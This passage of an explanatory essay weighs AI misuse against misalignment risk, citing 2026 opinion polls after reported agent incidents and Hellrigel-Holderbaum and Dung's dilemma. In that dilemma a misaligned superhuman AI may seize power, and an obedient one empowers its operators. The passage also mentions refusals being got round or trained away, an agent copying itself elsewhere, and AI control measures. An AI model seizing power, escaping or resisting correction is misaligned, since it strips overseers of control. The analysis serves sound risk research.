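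However, the "immediate harms" category mixed misuse with other harms. It included misinformation, which people often spread on purpose, but also biased decisions and job losses, which usually happen without anyone intending harm. So the experiments don't show how a warning about misalignment affects fear of misuse.

Five headlines also can't reproduce years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result counts against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open whether institutions shift their funding, experts and regulatory attention. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them, even if readers can easily worry about two things at once.

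### What the summer of 2026 changed

In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face had become public, Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans feared human users more and 33% feared AI agents more. These figures alone don't show whether the incident changed few minds or raised the share who feared AI agents more.

The poll can't support either conclusion, because nobody knows what the split was before the summer. A earlier split of 60% to 25% would mean that opinion moved towards fearing agents, while 45% to 40% would mean that it moved the other way, perhaps because people were reading about AI-assisted hackers. Even an identical split in the spring wouldn't prove that nobody changed their mind, since equal numbers could have switched in each direction.

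The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* comes closer to a before-and-after comparison ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). Since 2022, the group has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to name three likely causes of human extinction in the next century. The share who named AI, robots or something similar rose as follows:

| Survey | Share naming AI |
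|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026, after the agent incidents | 34% |

The latest rise of 10 points exceeds the margin of error of about 7, so awareness probably grew in 2026. The author thinks the "rogue AI summer" may have contributed, along with faster progress in AI. But the share had already risen by 9 points between April 2024 and December 2025, before any of that summer's incidents. The samples came from Prolific and weren't representative, and the author doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. As in the British survey of 2024, people who named AI didn't necessarily fear misalignment.

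Something besides the evidence also seems to influence opinion. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same AI progress and incidents. They may have followed different news, or political loyalties may have affected how they interpreted it.

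A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show who changed their minds and in which direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports a survey of 1,320 American adults, most of whom appear to belong to such a panel. The survey ended on 19 July 2026, the day OpenAI first detected suspicious activity by its agents, so it is a good record of opinion before the news. Surveying the same people again would reveal much more about the effect of the incident than polling different people.

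### Where the next effort does most good

Even a perfectly accurate ranking of the dangers wouldn't tell a government where to spend its next million pounds. That depends on

value of extra spending = size of the danger × share of it that the spending removes

The share of a risk that an extra pound removes usually shrinks as spending grows, because people tend to do the cheapest and most effective work first. As a rough rule, that share might be inversely proportional to what others already spend. Suppose misuse is expected to kill 60 people and misalignment 40, while the world spends £900 million a year on preventing misuse and £100 million on preventing misalignment. The next pound then does about six times as much good against misalignment, because 40 / 100 is six times 60 / 900. But if misalignment is so hard to prevent that each pound achieves only a tenth of what this rule predicts,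 misuse comes first again.

These figures are invented too, but they show that the exact ranking may matter less than it seems. Raising the estimate from 32% to 41% makes misalignment about 1.3 times as likely to be the greater danger. Differences in existing spending, or in how hard the problems are, could easily matter ten times as much, so a funder may learn more by asking what a particular project would achieve than by refining the ranking.

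### When obedience helps the wrong people

Efforts to reduce one danger can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a dilemma about future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system is misaligned, it may seize power because power is useful for almost any goal. If it does what its operators want, it gives them more power than any technology has ever given anyone, and they could use that power to rule everyone else.

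The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger of misuse follows from the meaning of alignment, since a fully aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the danger depends on whose goals the system serves. A system aligned with everyone's interests would have no reason to help one group dominate the others. Alignment also comes in degrees, and a system might be obedient enough not to rebel without reliably helping its operators carry out a long plan.

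It also matters whether a system's goals change with its operators' goals. A system whose goals match theirs only at the start may become misaligned as they change their minds. One that always adopts their latest goals avoids this, but is much more useful to a would-be dictator. Similarly, AI safety researchers often want systems that accept correction from people, but a thief could use this to give a stolen system new goals.

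The trade-off therefore depends on how alignment works in practice, and the paper's assessment of that is more pessimistic. Training a model to give answers that people prefer makes it more helpful, including to criminals. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. Anyone who controls a model can use the same training methods to give it worse goals. A model without any alignment, by contrast, would be too unpredictable to use for a complicated crime.

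In the spying campaign that used Claude, the training that made the model useful to the hackers also meant they had to lie to it to get its help.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques. They don't conclude that developers should give up on alignment, because whether a technique lowers the total risk depends on how much it changes each risk. If a technique cut the chance of a misalignment disaster from 10% to 4% and raised the chance of a misuse disaster from 5% to 8%, the total would fall from about 15% to 12%. If it instead raised the chance of a misuse disaster to 12%, the total would rise to about 16%.

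They think three kinds of work mostly avoid the trade-off. The first, robustness research, tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it or it meets an unfamiliar situation. This prevents some kinds of misuse without giving anyone a new way to set the model's goals, although a very stable model would also be harder to correct if its goals were bad from the start. The second, AI control, restricts and monitors a system so that it can't do much damage even if it tries. The third is good governance, which they consider especially important.

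### Work that reduces both dangers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures that lower one risk without raising the other "uniform improvements". Their main example is slowing the race between companies and between countries, because haste leads developers to neglect every kind of safety. They also suggest independent risk assessments before release, clear legal liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power.

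Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, lets independent researchers look for misalignment and prevents a few companies from holding all the power. It also gives the model to criminals and lets them remove its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think anyone can yet say whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

Some practical security work is easier to judge because it helps against both misuse and misalignment. When a company secures its model weights, it becomes harder for spies to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Fixing the familiar weaknesses that hackers exploited in autumn 2026 also leaves an escaped agent with fewer ways into other people's computers.

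People can support such measures while disagreeing about which danger is greater. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines a related dispute between researchers who stress social harms such as discrimination and those who stress losing control of AI. The two groups differ sharply on how likely uncontrollable agents are, but both want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals.

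The public seems to agree on at least one of these measures. In the Quinnipiac University Poll from September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 14% opposed this or gave no opinion. Even if all of them were among the 33% who feared AI agents more than human users, most of that group would still have supported the standards, and so would everyone who feared human users more.
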